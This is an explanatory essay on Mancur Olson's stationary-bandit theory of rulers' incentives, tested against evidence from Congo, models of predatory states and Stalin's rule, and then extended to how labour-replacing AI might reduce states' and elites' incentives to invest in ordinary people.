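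In Basile, however, they governed. They collected a poll tax in 94 per cent of their villages and ran courts and a tax administration. The average household paid them about $65 a year. In a given year, armed groups attacked 6 per cent of their villages, about half the rate elsewhere. In one area the village chiefs had asked the FDLR's leaders for protection, and the group sent five or six fighters to each village. During the same years, the FDLR was robbing villages it didn't control.

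In 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations launched an operation called Kimia II to drive the group out. About 30,000 soldiers faced at most 4,000 rebels. Congo's government had agreed to the operation as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so events in Basile are unlikely to have caused it. The rebels gave up the villages without a fight and moved into the nearby forest. They could no longer collect taxes, but they could raid at night because the army had too few soldiers to guard every village.

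The researchers compared the group's former villages with others in a sample of 239 villages, 18 of them in Basile. After the operation, the chance that the FDLR attacked one of its former villages in a given year rose by 24 percentage points, from 7 per cent. Robbery accounted for about 90 per cent of the increase. Some victims knew their attackers by name because they had lived alongside them for years.

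Henn and colleagues tested several other reasons why a defeated army might attack civilians. If the rebels had wanted their territory back, attempts at conquest should have increased, but they didn't. If they had wanted revenge, they should have targeted officials, militiamen and the chiefs' relatives, but they used informers to find richer households instead. The rebels had also lost most of their income, and poverty alone might have driven them to steal. In that case they should also have robbed the villages they could still tax, but they left those alone. The researchers also interviewed 22 of the fighters, who described 51 attacks and gave robbery as the motive for 42.

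One former fighter interviewed for the 2021 version of the study said that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it".

An average raid brought in goods worth about $5,500, while taxing a village brought in about $17,900 a year. A group that taxed a village instead of raiding it would come out ahead in less than four months, whereas the miller's tax would take 20 years to equal the price of his mill. The gap is this wide because poor villagers own little that raiders can carry away in an hour but earn something every week. Where people have few possessions and steady earnings, even a bandit who expects to last only a year has reason to settle and tax them.

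The four-month figure is much less certain than the rise in attacks. In their 2021 version, Henn and colleagues put the poll tax at about $500 per village per year, but the later figures imply nearly $12,000. At the lower estimate, a group would have to stay for years before taxing earned more than a raid of that size.

After the operation, the average household lost about $24 a year less to armed groups, counting both taxes and theft, but villagers were in more danger. The yearly chance that a village suffered a kidnapping rose from 6 to 30 per cent, and the chance of a rape there rose from 4 to 14 per cent. The FDLR had therefore taken more from villagers when it governed them than when it robbed them, and had given them mainly safety in return. The raids stopped after four or five years, apparently because the army had taken firm control and the rebels had left for other provinces. Taxes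 stayed lower, so people in Basile may eventually have gained.

The 2003 peace agreement offers a rough comparison. It brought rebels into the national army instead of chasing them into the forest, and violence did not rise in the villages they gave up. But many new armed groups formed afterwards, and some demanded army posts. Henn and colleagues think people learned from the agreement that rebellion is rewarded. Like the autocrat, the government could not make a credible promise, in this case to refuse the next group.

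### From villages to whole countries

The rebels in Basile behaved much as Olson's theory predicts, but the result should be applied to whole states with care. Kimia II took away the rebels' tax base but left them a forest to raid from. A fallen dictator is usually dead, in prison or abroad, so he is unlikely to raid his former subjects. He is more dangerous to them before he falls, when he expects to lose power but still commands the army. Former fighters told the researchers that they stole as much as possible when they expected to lose a village, but the measured rise in attacks came after the loss. The evidence from Basile also concerns a change from years of secure taxation to almost none. It doesn't show whether a president who expects 30 more years in power treats property better than one who expects 10, or whether the more secure president builds more schools or ports.

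In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996), Olson and three colleagues looked for evidence across countries. They argued that an autocrat respects property only because of the taxes he hopes to collect later, so he should respect it more when he can plan further ahead. They found what they called a "compelling" relationship between how long an autocrat had been in power and how secure property and contracts were in his country. The courts and individual rights that kept elections free also protected owners in lasting democracies, but not in new ones.

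How long a ruler has held power is an imperfect measure of how long he expects to keep it. A dictator who has ruled for 30 years may be secure, or he may be old and ill, with generals quarrelling over who will succeed him. The comparison would be more convincing if it used rulers' own expectations, but they seldom disclose them.

A later paper, *Property rights in dictatorships*, looks at succession instead, comparing monarchies with military, one-party and multiparty autocracies. It reports that monarchies protect property relatively well, and attributes this to dynastic succession and to courtiers' confidence that they will keep their places under the next king. Supporters who don't expect to survive a ruler's fall have the same reason as he does to grab what they can. This fits Olson's argument about heirs better than a count of years in office does. But several ruling monarchies, such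 as those of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, have large oil incomes, which may give them other reasons to leave private property alone.

Secure property could also lead to long reigns. Skaperdas credits this point to Herschel Grossman and Suk Jae Noh, who argued in 1994 that a ruler partly determines his own time horizon. A revolt is more likely to succeed if he taxes too heavily and spends too little on public goods, so his reign is likely to be shorter. If rulers who treat their subjects better last longer, long reigns and secure property would occur together across countries even if no ruler had ever changed his behaviour because he felt safe.

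This also means that a selfish ruler whose subjects can shorten his reign does best with a tax rate below the one that maximises his revenue. Take the autocrat from the earlier example, who taxes at 50 per cent and keeps 100 a year. With a discount rate of 2 per cent and a 10 per cent yearly risk of overthrow, his position is worth about 833. Suppose a tax of 40 per cent would leave him about 92 a year but reduce the yearly risk to 9 per cent. His position would then be worth about 838, slightly more than before, and his subjects would keep about 276 a year instead of 200.

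The same mechanism can trap a weak ruler. If he expects to fall soon whatever he does, he has little to lose by taking everything now, and the anger this causes brings his fall closer. Cutting taxes also doesn't protect him if the danger is unrelated to them. Even if the FDLR had halved its poll tax in Basile, the army would still have come, because Congo's government had promised Rwanda the operation.

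## How a secure ruler can still leave subjects worse off

Olson thought that a secure ruler, however greedy, would leave his subjects better off than anarchy would. But Moselle and Polak (2001), in *A Model of a Predatory State*, modelled a primitive state whose rulers extort taxes for their own ends, and found that its people can produce less and be worse off than under organised banditry or anarchy. Such a state can still look like one its subjects agreed to set up, because its rulers may protect them.

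### What protection costs the people it protects

The men who protect a village from bandits can also take its grain, and they are usually better armed than the bandits. Konrad and Skaperdas (2006) built a model around this fact in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, and Skaperdas later gave a simpler version.

In a simple model, 100 people live without a government, and each either farms or robs. A farmer divides his time between growing food and guarding it, and the fraction of his time he spends guarding is the fraction of his crop he keeps. He does best by splitting his time equally. He then grows half of the one unit he could grow full time and keeps half of that, or a quarter of a unit. People take up robbery whenever it brings in more than farming, so the two incomes end up equal, with 50 farmers and 50 bandits. Total output is 25 units, compared with 100 if everyone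 farmed full time.

Now a ruler arrives and hires 20 people as guards, who protect crops more efficiently than farmers can on their own. This is enough to end banditry, and the other 80 people farm. Output rises from 25 to 40. But the farmers now have to protect their grain from the ruler, since no court will hold him to a lower tax. If they can keep as much from him as they could from bandits, they still spend half their time hiding and guarding grain, and still keep a quarter of a unit each. The ruler pays his guards the same, because they could earn no more by farming. He keeps the remaining 15, which is the entire gain from ending banditry.

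Konrad and Skaperdas think a ruler with soldiers can probably take grain more easily than bandits can. In their second example, a farmer who spends half his time on guard keeps only a quarter of his crop from the ruler, so he spends two-thirds of his time on guard instead. He grows less and ends up with about 0.15 units. In Skaperdas's version, total output is 30. The subjects' combined income falls from 25 to 14.8, while the ruler's rises only from 15 to 15.2, but that gain would be enough for him to refuse to bind himself to the lower tax.

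Output in this case is still higher than under anarchy. Konrad and Skaperdas lower it by adding an elite corps that watches the guards and helps collect the tribute. If 20 of the 100 people serve in the corps, output drops to 24, and the ruler still keeps about 9. Output falls below the level of anarchy only if the corps includes more than a sixth of the population, which would be very large for a palace guard. The claim that subjects can lose therefore looks much stronger than the claim that the whole economy shrinks.

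One reply is that anarchy in these examples is rather mild. The bandits work alone, nobody dies, and farmers keep half their crop, whereas Olson's roving bandits leave people with little reason to grow anything. The models also include only income and leave out safety, which people value highly. The villagers of Basile lost less to armed groups once the FDLR stopped governing them, but they were in more danger.

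A ruler and his farmers might also agree that he will take less than he could and they will stop hiding grain. Game theorists have shown that patient players who deal with each other indefinitely can sustain such cooperation, because each can threaten to return to hostility if the other cheats. Skaperdas doubts that this would work here, because thousands of farmers would have to agree on what counts as cheating and how to punish it. A ruler who overtaxed them one year could also apologise and ask to start again, and if they would accept, their threat would not be credible. Moselle and Polak (1997), in an earlier version of their paper, let subjects form expectations about the taxes of a long-lived king and reached similarly pessimistic conclusions.

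Real rulers seem to do somewhat better than this. Even the FDLR kept to a regular tax in Basile rather than taking all it could find. But the outside armed groups in Sánchez de la Sierra's study were much like Skaperdas's first ruler, since they protected their mines and left the villagers no better off.

### When a useful road makes people poorer

In Olson's model, the ruler's tax rate stays the same however much he spends on public goods, so anything that raises output helps his subjects. Moselle and Polak let the tax rate change and found that a ruler's ability to provide public goods can reduce his subjects' welfare. The ruler also chooses the goods that increase his revenue, which may not be the ones that help his subjects most.

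An invented extension of Skaperdas's example illustrates this. Suppose the first ruler builds a road into the hills. The road makes every hour of farming 50% more productive, but it also lets his collectors reach the places where farmers used to hide grain, so he can now take grain as easily as the harsher ruler can. Output rises from 40 to 45, and the ruler's income rises from 15 to about 23 before he pays for the road. His subjects' combined income falls from 25 to about 22. They would be right to oppose the road, even though it makes their land more productive.

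Moselle and Polak found that corrupt side deals with bandits can also raise a ruler's revenue while reducing output and making his people worse off. They questioned Olson's view of why stateless places are poor, arguing that poverty may instead keep a state from forming. That fits Sánchez de la Sierra's finding that armed groups settled where there was wealth to tax.

### How competing rulers waste the gains from order

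A ruler who keeps 15 units a year will attract rivals. Suppose several rulers divide the territory, and each one's share of the farmers equals his share of all the warriors. Every ruler then has to hire warriors to hold his land, and his neighbours hire more in response. The table applies Skaperdas's formulas to a population of 100, with no cost to setting up as a ruler.

| Who rules | Farmers | Bandits | Guards | Warriors | Output | Kept by rulers | Kept by everyone else |
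|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| One ruler | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| One ruler who takes grain more easily | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 15.2 | 14.8 |
| Two rulers | 57 | 0 | 14 | 29 | 28.6 | 3.6 | 25 |
| Four rulers | 50 | 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

With four rulers, output is the same as under anarchy. Guards and warriors replace the bandits and consume everything the bandits used to take. Konrad and Skaperdas call this a "tragedy of coercion".

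Competition between shops helps customers because they can go elsewhere. Some economic historians have argued that European rulers also had to compete, by offering lower taxes to people who could move, and that this contributed to the rise of the West. Konrad and Skaperdas don't deny that such competition happened, but they think rulers fought over people who couldn't leave much more often. From Mesopotamia to feudal Europe, most farmers stayed on the land while one lord replaced another.

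Olson saw part of this problem. He noted that war shortens a ruler's time horizon for any piece of land, and that the advantages of stationary banditry are greatest where a territory has natural frontiers. The earliest states mostly arose on farmland surrounded by desert, mountains or sea. Such barriers protect subjects from other rulers and reduce the need for warriors. But because they make it harder for a defeated people to leave, as Olson noted, they also weaken subjects' protection from their own ruler.

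A ruler's patience can also make his subjects worse off. If he wins a war, he gains land that will pay for his next army, so the more he cares about the future, the more he values winning. Skaperdas points to models in which this makes conflict more intense. The ruler who protected the miller's property in the earlier example because he was patient could therefore send the miller's son to war for the same reason.

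Rulers have sometimes found ways to stop wasting their income on fighting each other. In late medieval Genoa, rival clans ended decades of fighting by hiring an outsider, the *podestà*, for a year at a time to keep order. He had too little power to take sides effectively. The arrangement seems to have worked well for several decades. It suggests that rulers can recover much of what they lose to conflict, but it doesn't give them a reason to share the savings with farmers.

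Farmers in the model do best when they guard one another without a ruler. Their groups have to stay small, because in a large group each member leaves the guarding to the others. But a small group next to a large army has to spend so much time on defence that it has little left for farming. Konrad and Skaperdas found no example in which self-governing groups survived alongside rulers in the long run. Skaperdas suggests that the Italian city-states survived because trade and manufacturing made them richer than their neighbours. Olson may be right that a stationary bandit is often better than anarchy, even if such bandits are one reason people couldn't have self-government, which would have been better than either.

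### Rulers who would rather keep the country poor

In the previous section, a ruler could prolong his reign by treating his subjects better. Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, shows how providing for them can instead shorten it, because roads and other public investments raise output but also make it easier for opponents to organise. A ruler with a larger share of output gains more from each road, as Olson thought, but also has more to lose if he is overthrown. Robinson shows that the second effect can outweigh the first, so a ruler with a larger share may build less. Valuable minerals make this more likely, because they add to what he would lose without making roads more productive.

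The roads of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, are his best example. President Mobutu, who ruled from 1965 to 1997, thought that good roads would help citizens act against him. By the late 1970s only about 6,000 of the country's 90,000 miles of road were left. Rafael Trujillo had a very encompassing interest in the Dominican Republic, since he controlled about 85 per cent of its economy, yet he avoided building roads to country villages. Russia under Nicholas I and the Habsburg Empire under Metternich had earlier held back railways, partly for fear that they might spread revolution. In 1850 Russia had 501 kilometres of track, compared with 9,797 in Britain.

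These cases undermine the idea that a big enough stake guarantees good policy, but they don't prove that big stakes cause bad policy. Trujillo acquired much of his share by seizing land and businesses, so his stake may have resulted from misrule rather than caused it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, also reached a conclusion more favourable to Olson. In their model, rulers are unlikely to block development when they face strong political competition or are highly entrenched. The rulers more likely to block it are those in between, who have few competitors but a real chance of losing power.

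This is hard to reconcile with Robinson's description of the Somozas in Nicaragua and the Duvaliers in Haiti, who he thinks felt secure for years while their countries' economies stagnated. Perhaps they felt secure because they had kept those countries poor and disorganised. If so, they had as much reason as ever to avoid building roads, and an outsider who inferred their incentives from how safe they looked would be wrong.

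### Stalin and the pursuit of power

All of these rulers want revenue, or at least to keep the position that brings it in. In *Are stationary bandits better?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Stalin and Mao may have wanted personal power, or something "even more idiosyncratic". He adds that a stationary bandit may resist liberalisation harder than a roving one because the stationary bandit has more to lose.

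Stalin is a good test of Olson's theory, because Olson treated him as an unusually successful stationary bandit and historians can now read much of his correspondence. Some of what he did fits the theory well. Gregory and Harrison (2004), in *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism*, describe a dictator who wants the largest possible gap between what workers produce and what they consume. If he pays them too little, they turn up late or drunk, work slowly, or even strike. Paying a wage they think is fair would get the most output, but he keeps more by paying somewhat less, because the last increases in wages cost him more than the extra output is worth.

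Between 1928 and 1937, Stalin moved nearly 30 per cent of Soviet national product out of private consumption and into investment and government purchases. He still watched the workers' supplies closely. When productivity fell in a city, he took it as a sign that people there were short of goods and personally ordered more. His rule for rationing was that anyone who did not work on industrialisation would not eat. This is very close to how a rancher cares for his cattle, and it implies that such a ruler would not provide for people whose work he didn't need.

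Farmers fared far worse. After Stalin forced them onto collective farms, yields collapsed while the state took a larger share of the harvest. This, along with bad weather and planning errors, caused the famine of 1932–33, when farmers could be executed for petty theft from the farms' stocks. Gregory and Harrison cite research finding that the leadership did not plan the famine and later tried to relieve it. Collectivisation probably didn't even produce the surplus for investment that Stalin wanted. A ruler can have the incentives Olson described and still badly misjudge what will increase his revenue.

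Stalin used the Great Terror of 1937–38 to remove people he thought might turn against him in a war. Historians have found no substantial evidence that he meant it to solve economic problems, so it is harder to explain as a mistake about revenue.

*Bergson's Basic Hypothesis and the Soviet Archives* (Gregory 2003) compares Olson's stationary bandit with a "selfish" dictator who hands out resources to win political loyalty. Stalin's decisions could support either view. He scolded ministers for grabbing foreign currency for their own industries, as the owner of a whole economy might. But he also angrily ordered a minister to get grain to western Georgia, part of his political base, while treating people elsewhere who complained of hunger as counter-revolutionaries. According to a review from the Independent Institute, Gregory's later book concludes that Stalin's decisions served his political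 aims and were not economically rational.

Olson had a partial answer to Cowen. He wrote that palaces and Imelda Marcos's three thousand pairs of shoes were expensive, but that autocrats cost society much more through their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains. A ruler who wants to conquer his neighbours needs steel, grain and soldiers, so he has as much reason to raise output as one who wants palaces. This explains most of Stalin's industrial policy. It fails where power and revenue conflict, as they did in the Terror. If defenders of the theory answered every such case by adding to the list of things rulers want, no ruler's conduct could count as evidence against it.

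### Taxable output and welfare

Much of Olson's argument survives these objections, since a ruler who lives on taxes still has a reason to increase the output he can tax. Even Mobutu had that reason, though his fear of losing power outweighed it. But higher output doesn't necessarily make a ruler's subjects better off, because their income also depends on how much they can keep from him.

Suppose the ruler who built the road into the hills could have chosen another route that made farming just as productive but left grain as easy to hide as before. Output would then be 60, and his subjects would keep 37.5. With the hill road, output is 45 and they keep about 22. If the two routes cost the same to build, he would choose the hill road, because it brings him 22.8 a year instead of 22.5.

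## What happens when income no longer depends on subjects' work

The rulers in the examples so far lived off their subjects' work. A ruler who strikes oil, or comes to own machines that earn money without his subjects' help, may no longer need their taxes. In Olson's model, he still builds a road if his share of the extra output covers the cost, and that can be true even if he gets nearly all his income from somewhere else.

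Arguments about AI often treat three changes as one: the ruler gains a new income, his subjects' work loses value, and he finds a more profitable use for the money he spent on them. Extending the earlier example, in which a ruler with a half share spends 100 on public goods, can separate them. The extension is invented and does not come from McGuire and Olson.

### Three changes to one ruler's accounts

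In the example, public spending of G brings the ruler 20√G in tax. If he also receives a fixed sum R every year, whatever he does, he keeps

R + 20√G − G

The fixed sum makes him richer by the same amount at every level of spending, so he still does best at G = 100. If R is 900, his subjects supply only 18 per cent of his revenue, but he builds them the same roads as before because the last unit he spends on roads still brings back one unit in tax.

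If the ruler instead has no outside income and the value of people's work falls tenfold, the 80 in the output formula becomes 8. Public spending then brings in only 2√G, and the ruler does best at G = 1, a hundredth of what he spent before. Output falls from 400 to 4, and his subjects keep 2. If he had gone on spending 100, output would have been 40 and they would have kept 20. He cuts their public goods just as their work loses its value, even though all his revenue still comes from them.

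Suppose instead that subjects' skills and land are as productive as before, but the ruler can put money into AI capital, such as data centres and robots, and get back 4 for every unit. He cuts public goods until the last unit he spends on them also returns 4, which happens at G = 6.25. He loses 150 in tax, but the 93.75 he moved into AI capital earns him 375. His subjects keep 50 instead of 200.

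| Situation | Spent on public goods | People's output | People keep after tax | People's share of the ruler's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 400 | 200 | 100% |
| Outside income of 900 | 100 | 400 | 200 | 18% |
| People's work worth a tenth as much | 1 | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| AI capital returns 4 per unit | 6.25 | 100 | 50 | 12% |
| Cheaper work and AI capital together | 0.06 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

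The share of revenue that comes from people is a bad guide to how much the ruler spends on them. In one case people produce 18 per cent of revenue and he spends 100 units on them, while in another they produce all of it and he spends 1. His incentive to spend depends on the return to the next unit he spends on people.

The exact figures depend on the square root in the formula. With a fourth root, which makes the returns to public spending diminish faster, a tenfold fall in the value of work would still cut public goods, but by a factor of about 22 instead of 100.

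Outside income can lead a ruler to provide less, though. Robinson argued that roads can help a ruler's opponents to organise, and a ruler with a mine has more to lose if they succeed. Suppose that raising public spending from 81 to 100 increases the yearly risk of overthrow from 10 to 10.1 per cent, and that the ruler's discount rate is 2 per cent. Without outside income, his position is worth about 826 if he spends 100 and 825 if he spends 81, so he spends 100. An outside income of 900 doesn't change what the roads earn him, but it gives him ten times as much to lose. His position is then worth about 8,264 if he spends 100 and 8,325 if he spends 81, so he spends 81.

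AI capital also crowds out spending on people only while money is scarce and AI can absorb more of it at a high return. If the ruler could invest only 50 units in AI before the returns dropped off, he would invest those and spend the rest on roads. If he could borrow cheaply, he would do both. The same is true of other resources that machines and people both use, such as land or electricity.

Machines also need some public goods. Suppose that people's work is worth a tenth as much as before, but that the ruler's machines bring him another 20√G because they depend on ports, power lines and protection from thieves. He then does best by spending 121, more than he did when his income came from his subjects' work. If people could use all of those goods, they would keep 22 instead of 2. But he would choose goods that suit the machines, and a substation next to a data centre helps a village much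 less than a clinic would.

A fall in the value of people's work would affect a democracy too. In the original example, a majority earning at least a third of market income spent 225 on public goods, the most that Olson's model allows a government that has to tax production. If everyone's work were worth a tenth as much and the government had no other income, the same majority would spend 2.25, because its members would earn too little to pay for more. A democracy with a large income from machines could do much better, but it would need a reason other than raising output to spend that income on people.

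### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the argument about AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of online essays. They write that "powerful actors", meaning states, companies and other large organisations, invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten an organisation's hold on power, for example by voting. Technology companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because programmers were scarce and could leave. If AI did the same work more cheaply, companies would no longer have a reason to pay programmers, and states would no longer have a reason to train them.

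The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse by their citizens than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine think that advanced AI resembles oil more than it resembles the plough or the steam engine, because it takes immense capital to develop and a few companies and states will probably control it. They call a country that lives mainly on income from such a resource a *rentier state*, and they expect AI to have worse effects than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and they need people to work the wells. AI keeps improving and could eventually replace those workers too.

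Drago and Laine apply this to schools. They think "there won't be an incentive to fund schools", even if parents always want a human teacher, as people who fear automation are often told they will. They say the same of welfare for the unemployed and expect states to cut public funding drastically. People who had lost their wages would then depend on charity from whoever controlled the machines.

The oil comparison makes this argument look weaker than it is. Drago and Laine write of rentier states that "building better schools doesn't earn them more money", but in Olson's model it would. A country with oil can still tax well-educated workers on top of its oil income, just as the ruler with an outside income of 900 keeps building roads. If oil states neglect schools, there must be another reason. Their rulers may fear educated opponents, or find tax collection too much trouble when they are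 already rich. Oil states also differ so much in what they provide that oil income alone can't explain their choices.

Labour-replacing AI would lower the return on schooling itself. If machines do every job a pupil might train for at a lower cost, the training adds almost nothing that a state can tax. This fall in the value of work gives a selfish ruler a reason to close schools, whether he has oil, AI companies or no other income at all. Drago and Laine's claim about schools therefore holds if AI makes people's work nearly worthless. A later section discusses what human work would earn alongside AI.

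Their claim about infrastructure and courts is harder to defend. They list both among the investments that would stop paying off, yet AI companies need power lines, enforceable contracts and police to prevent chip theft. A state living on taxes from such companies would have good reason to provide these. People living there would still get some benefit from working courts, if the courts heard their cases.

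Drago and Laine also argue that a state which taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind states that didn't. In a later essay in *The Intelligence Curse*, they support this with a model by MacInnes and colleagues, in which states have to adopt whatever social arrangements keep them competitive, even if their people are worse off. This adds a threat from rival states to the AI capital case. A ruler who would accept a lower return in order to build clinics may not dare to if a neighbouring state puts all its spare output into robots. How much this matters depends on the share of output needed to support people. If supporting them took a fifth of today's output, and output then grew tenfold, the same support would take a fiftieth. That would still be a disadvantage between evenly matched states, but probably not a decisive one.

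Drago and Laine propose watching where states get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average state's revenue in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries. They compare this with oil's share of revenue, which is about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. When other countries' revenues look more like Norway's and Saudi Arabia's, they write, the intelligence curse will be taking hold.

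On this measure, little had happened by 2023, when corporate taxes made up an average of 11.9 per cent of tax revenue, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). But the differences between countries make the indicator look doubtful. Colombia had the highest share, at 32.4 per cent, followed by Norway at 28.8 and Chile at 25.3, while Germany's was 6 and Latvia's 4.2. Norway's high share does not mean that it neglects its people. Drago and Laine praise it as a country that escaped the resource curse, and credit the strong democracy and capable bureaucracy it had before it found oil.

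The indicator could also miss the danger. If people's work lost its value before a state found another income, people would still supply most of its shrunken revenue, as in the third row of the table. A better indicator would be how much extra tax a government eventually collects when a person gets another year of school. That is harder to measure than the revenue mix, but much closer to what a selfish ruler would want to know.

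Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, repeat the comparison with rentier states and recommend a tax on tokens, the units of text AI companies bill for. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would get some of the money. The tax might help balance the budget, but it wouldn't restore a ruler's reason to spend the money on people, because it is one more outside income. Irwin and colleagues seem aware of this, since they want the tax passed before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

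### Carvalho on the end of mutual dependence

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) focuses on elites' need for labour instead of revenue. Feudal lords specialised in violence and could not grow their own food, so they protected peasants in return for labour. Factory owners needed workers who were healthy, literate and not on strike. A country's output, inventions and military strength grew with the size and skill of its population. Carvalho thinks that AI and humanoid robots could break this mutual dependence for the first time, leaving the elite with no material interest in everyone else's health or productivity. He expects the elite would then undo reforms such as public education and see no reason to support a universal basic income. He presents this as an unlikely worst case.

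This is a claim about the value of work, so the problem with the oil comparison doesn't apply to it. It also doesn't depend on a few companies controlling AI. Carvalho, writing in January 2025 just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, accepted that cheap AI would reduce the leading companies' power. But cheaper robots would not increase a landowner's need for farmhands. Cheap AI would help people mainly if they owned some of it.

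Carvalho adds that people may become less productive in absolute terms. In 2023 a Google DeepMind program went from about average in coding contests to beating 85 per cent of entrants. A school pupil who reads about this has less reason to learn to code, so the next group of programmers is weaker, and companies have more reason to use the machine. A selfish ruler would speed this up. In the example, halving the value of people's work cuts public goods from 100 to 25, and if those include schools, the next generation is even less skilled. Carvalho's closest precedents are societies that colonisers had broken up by force, where people lost far more than a reason to study. He doesn't estimate how fast the decline might happen.

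His prediction about welfare is less convincing, because much of modern welfare never paid for itself in Olson's sense. A retired weaver adds almost nothing to taxable output, whatever the state spends on him. Yet poverty among old people in the United States fell from 30 to 13 per cent between 1967 and 2000, and Carvalho cites research that attributes the whole improvement to higher Social Security benefits. He thinks the country can't afford the system in its present form, but that politicians can't abolish it. Pensions may pay for themselves a little by giving younger people a reason to stay in taxed jobs, but politicians surely keep them mainly because pensioners vote.

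Carvalho's own account of history supports the same conclusion. He says that Western countries built their welfare states because they feared socialist revolution. If so, making work worthless would not by itself end pensions or health care, but it would remove workers' power to stop production by striking, which was one reason elites feared them. Carvalho doubts that votes and the threat of unrest would be enough to preserve these benefits without that power, because AI could also help governments watch and suppress their opponents.

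Like Drago and Laine, he sometimes treats the state and the owners of AI as a single elite, but he separates them when he discusses tax. Suppose a family owns a car factory. It sells cars, buys food and clothes, and pays cleaners and gardeners, and the state taxes many of these transactions. If the family converted the factory to make robots, and used them to clean the house and grow food on its own land, it would have everything it wanted without any sales or wages for the state to tax.

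A state in that position would have to bargain. Carvalho expects governments to shift taxes from workers to AI companies, and expects the companies to gain a large say in how governments spend the money. Olson's argument would then apply to the companies much as it once applied to farmers. A government that depended on their taxes would have an encompassing interest in their output and would provide them with cheap land, reliable electricity and armed guards.

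### Would producers still need customers?

Many people find this argument implausible because companies need customers. If machines took everyone's job, nobody could afford what the machines made, so the owners would have to make sure people had money to spend.

Suppose a company hands out 100 to the public, and people spend all of it on the company's goods, which cost 60 to make. The company gets its 100 back but has lost the 60 it spent on the goods, so it would have done better to keep the money and make nothing. In practice, people would spend most of the 100 elsewhere, and the company would lose more. A ruler who hands out 100 and taxes half of what people spend gets back only 50. Customers are valuable to a seller because they bring in money from elsewhere, which people living on the seller's gift can't do.

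The objection is stronger when factories stand idle for lack of buyers, as in a recession. Giving people money could then restart the factories and raise output. By the reciprocal rule, a ruler with a half share would gain if each unit he handed out raised output by more than two units. But he could also restart the factories by ordering goods for himself, and he would then keep what they made, which might be warships, a palace, or anything else that takes many robots to build.

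Drago and Laine give much the same answer. States want territory and security, and rich people might want to colonise Mars or enjoy themselves, so there would still be plenty to produce. They expect cafés and marketing firms to gradually disappear as ordinary people lose their incomes, while landlords and energy companies sell to the owners of AI and to one another. The family Carvalho describes, with the converted car factory, doesn't even need to sell. He thinks the average person would be valued "as a consumer, and only as long as they have some wealth left".

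That last condition gives the objection some force for a while. People with savings, houses or pensions would remain worthwhile customers after they lost their jobs. Companies that sell to them would have a reason to want the government to support their incomes, as long as somebody else paid for it. But no café would fund those incomes by itself, because it would pay the whole cost and get a tiny part of the spending. It would face the same choice as the villager deciding whether to keep watch at night. The cafés could lobby together, as Olson's narrow groups do, but their lobby would lose members and money as their customers grew poorer.

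*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood 2026) distinguishes a stage in which the objection holds for the economy as a whole from a later one in which it fails. In the first stage, machines do most of the work, but people still consume most of what the machines produce. Governments could then fund themselves largely through consumption taxes, which apply to spending whether the money came from wages, shares or rent. A government funded this way would want total spending to be high, but it would gain as much from one rich yacht buyer as from a thousand ordinary shoppers who together spent the same amount.

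Later on, autonomous AI systems might use a growing share of resources for purposes unrelated to human consumption, such as building more AI systems. Taxes on human spending would then miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting. People could take a slice of the AI systems' growing stock of capital every year, and taking less now would leave more for later. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 per cent.

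This puts humanity in the position of Olson's stationary bandit, living off a productive population of machines and limiting what it takes because it expects to stay. Korinek and Lockwood assume that a government acting for human beings can collect the tax and wants to share the proceeds. They don't explain why it would want to, because their subject is what such a government should do. Their model does answer the customer objection, because its economy can keep growing while people buy a shrinking share of what it makes.

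### Work, taxes and automation in 2026

None of this had happened by the end of 2026, but workers' share of income was falling in the United States. The labour share fell from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026), then to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, the lowest on record (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). On a broader measure, pay and benefits fell to a record low of 49.6 per cent of all domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 was on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

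AI can't have caused most of this fall. Barr of the Federal Reserve noted in a speech, covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), that the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to drop in 2001. That was two decades before companies had AI systems capable of much office work.

A falling labour share also doesn't mean that people's work is becoming less valuable to a ruler. Korinek and Lockwood prove that the most a government can raise from taxes on work, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches one. Irwin and colleagues give the formula as

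(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. With ε at 0.5, a labour share of 60 per cent allows taxes on work worth up to 46 per cent of output, and a labour share of 6 per cent allows less than 6. But suppose that output grew twentyfold in the meantime, from 100 to 2,000. The most that the government could collect from work would then rise from 46 to about 117. Workers would be earning twice as much as before, and a selfish ruler would have more reason to keep them healthy, unless AI capital offered him a better return.

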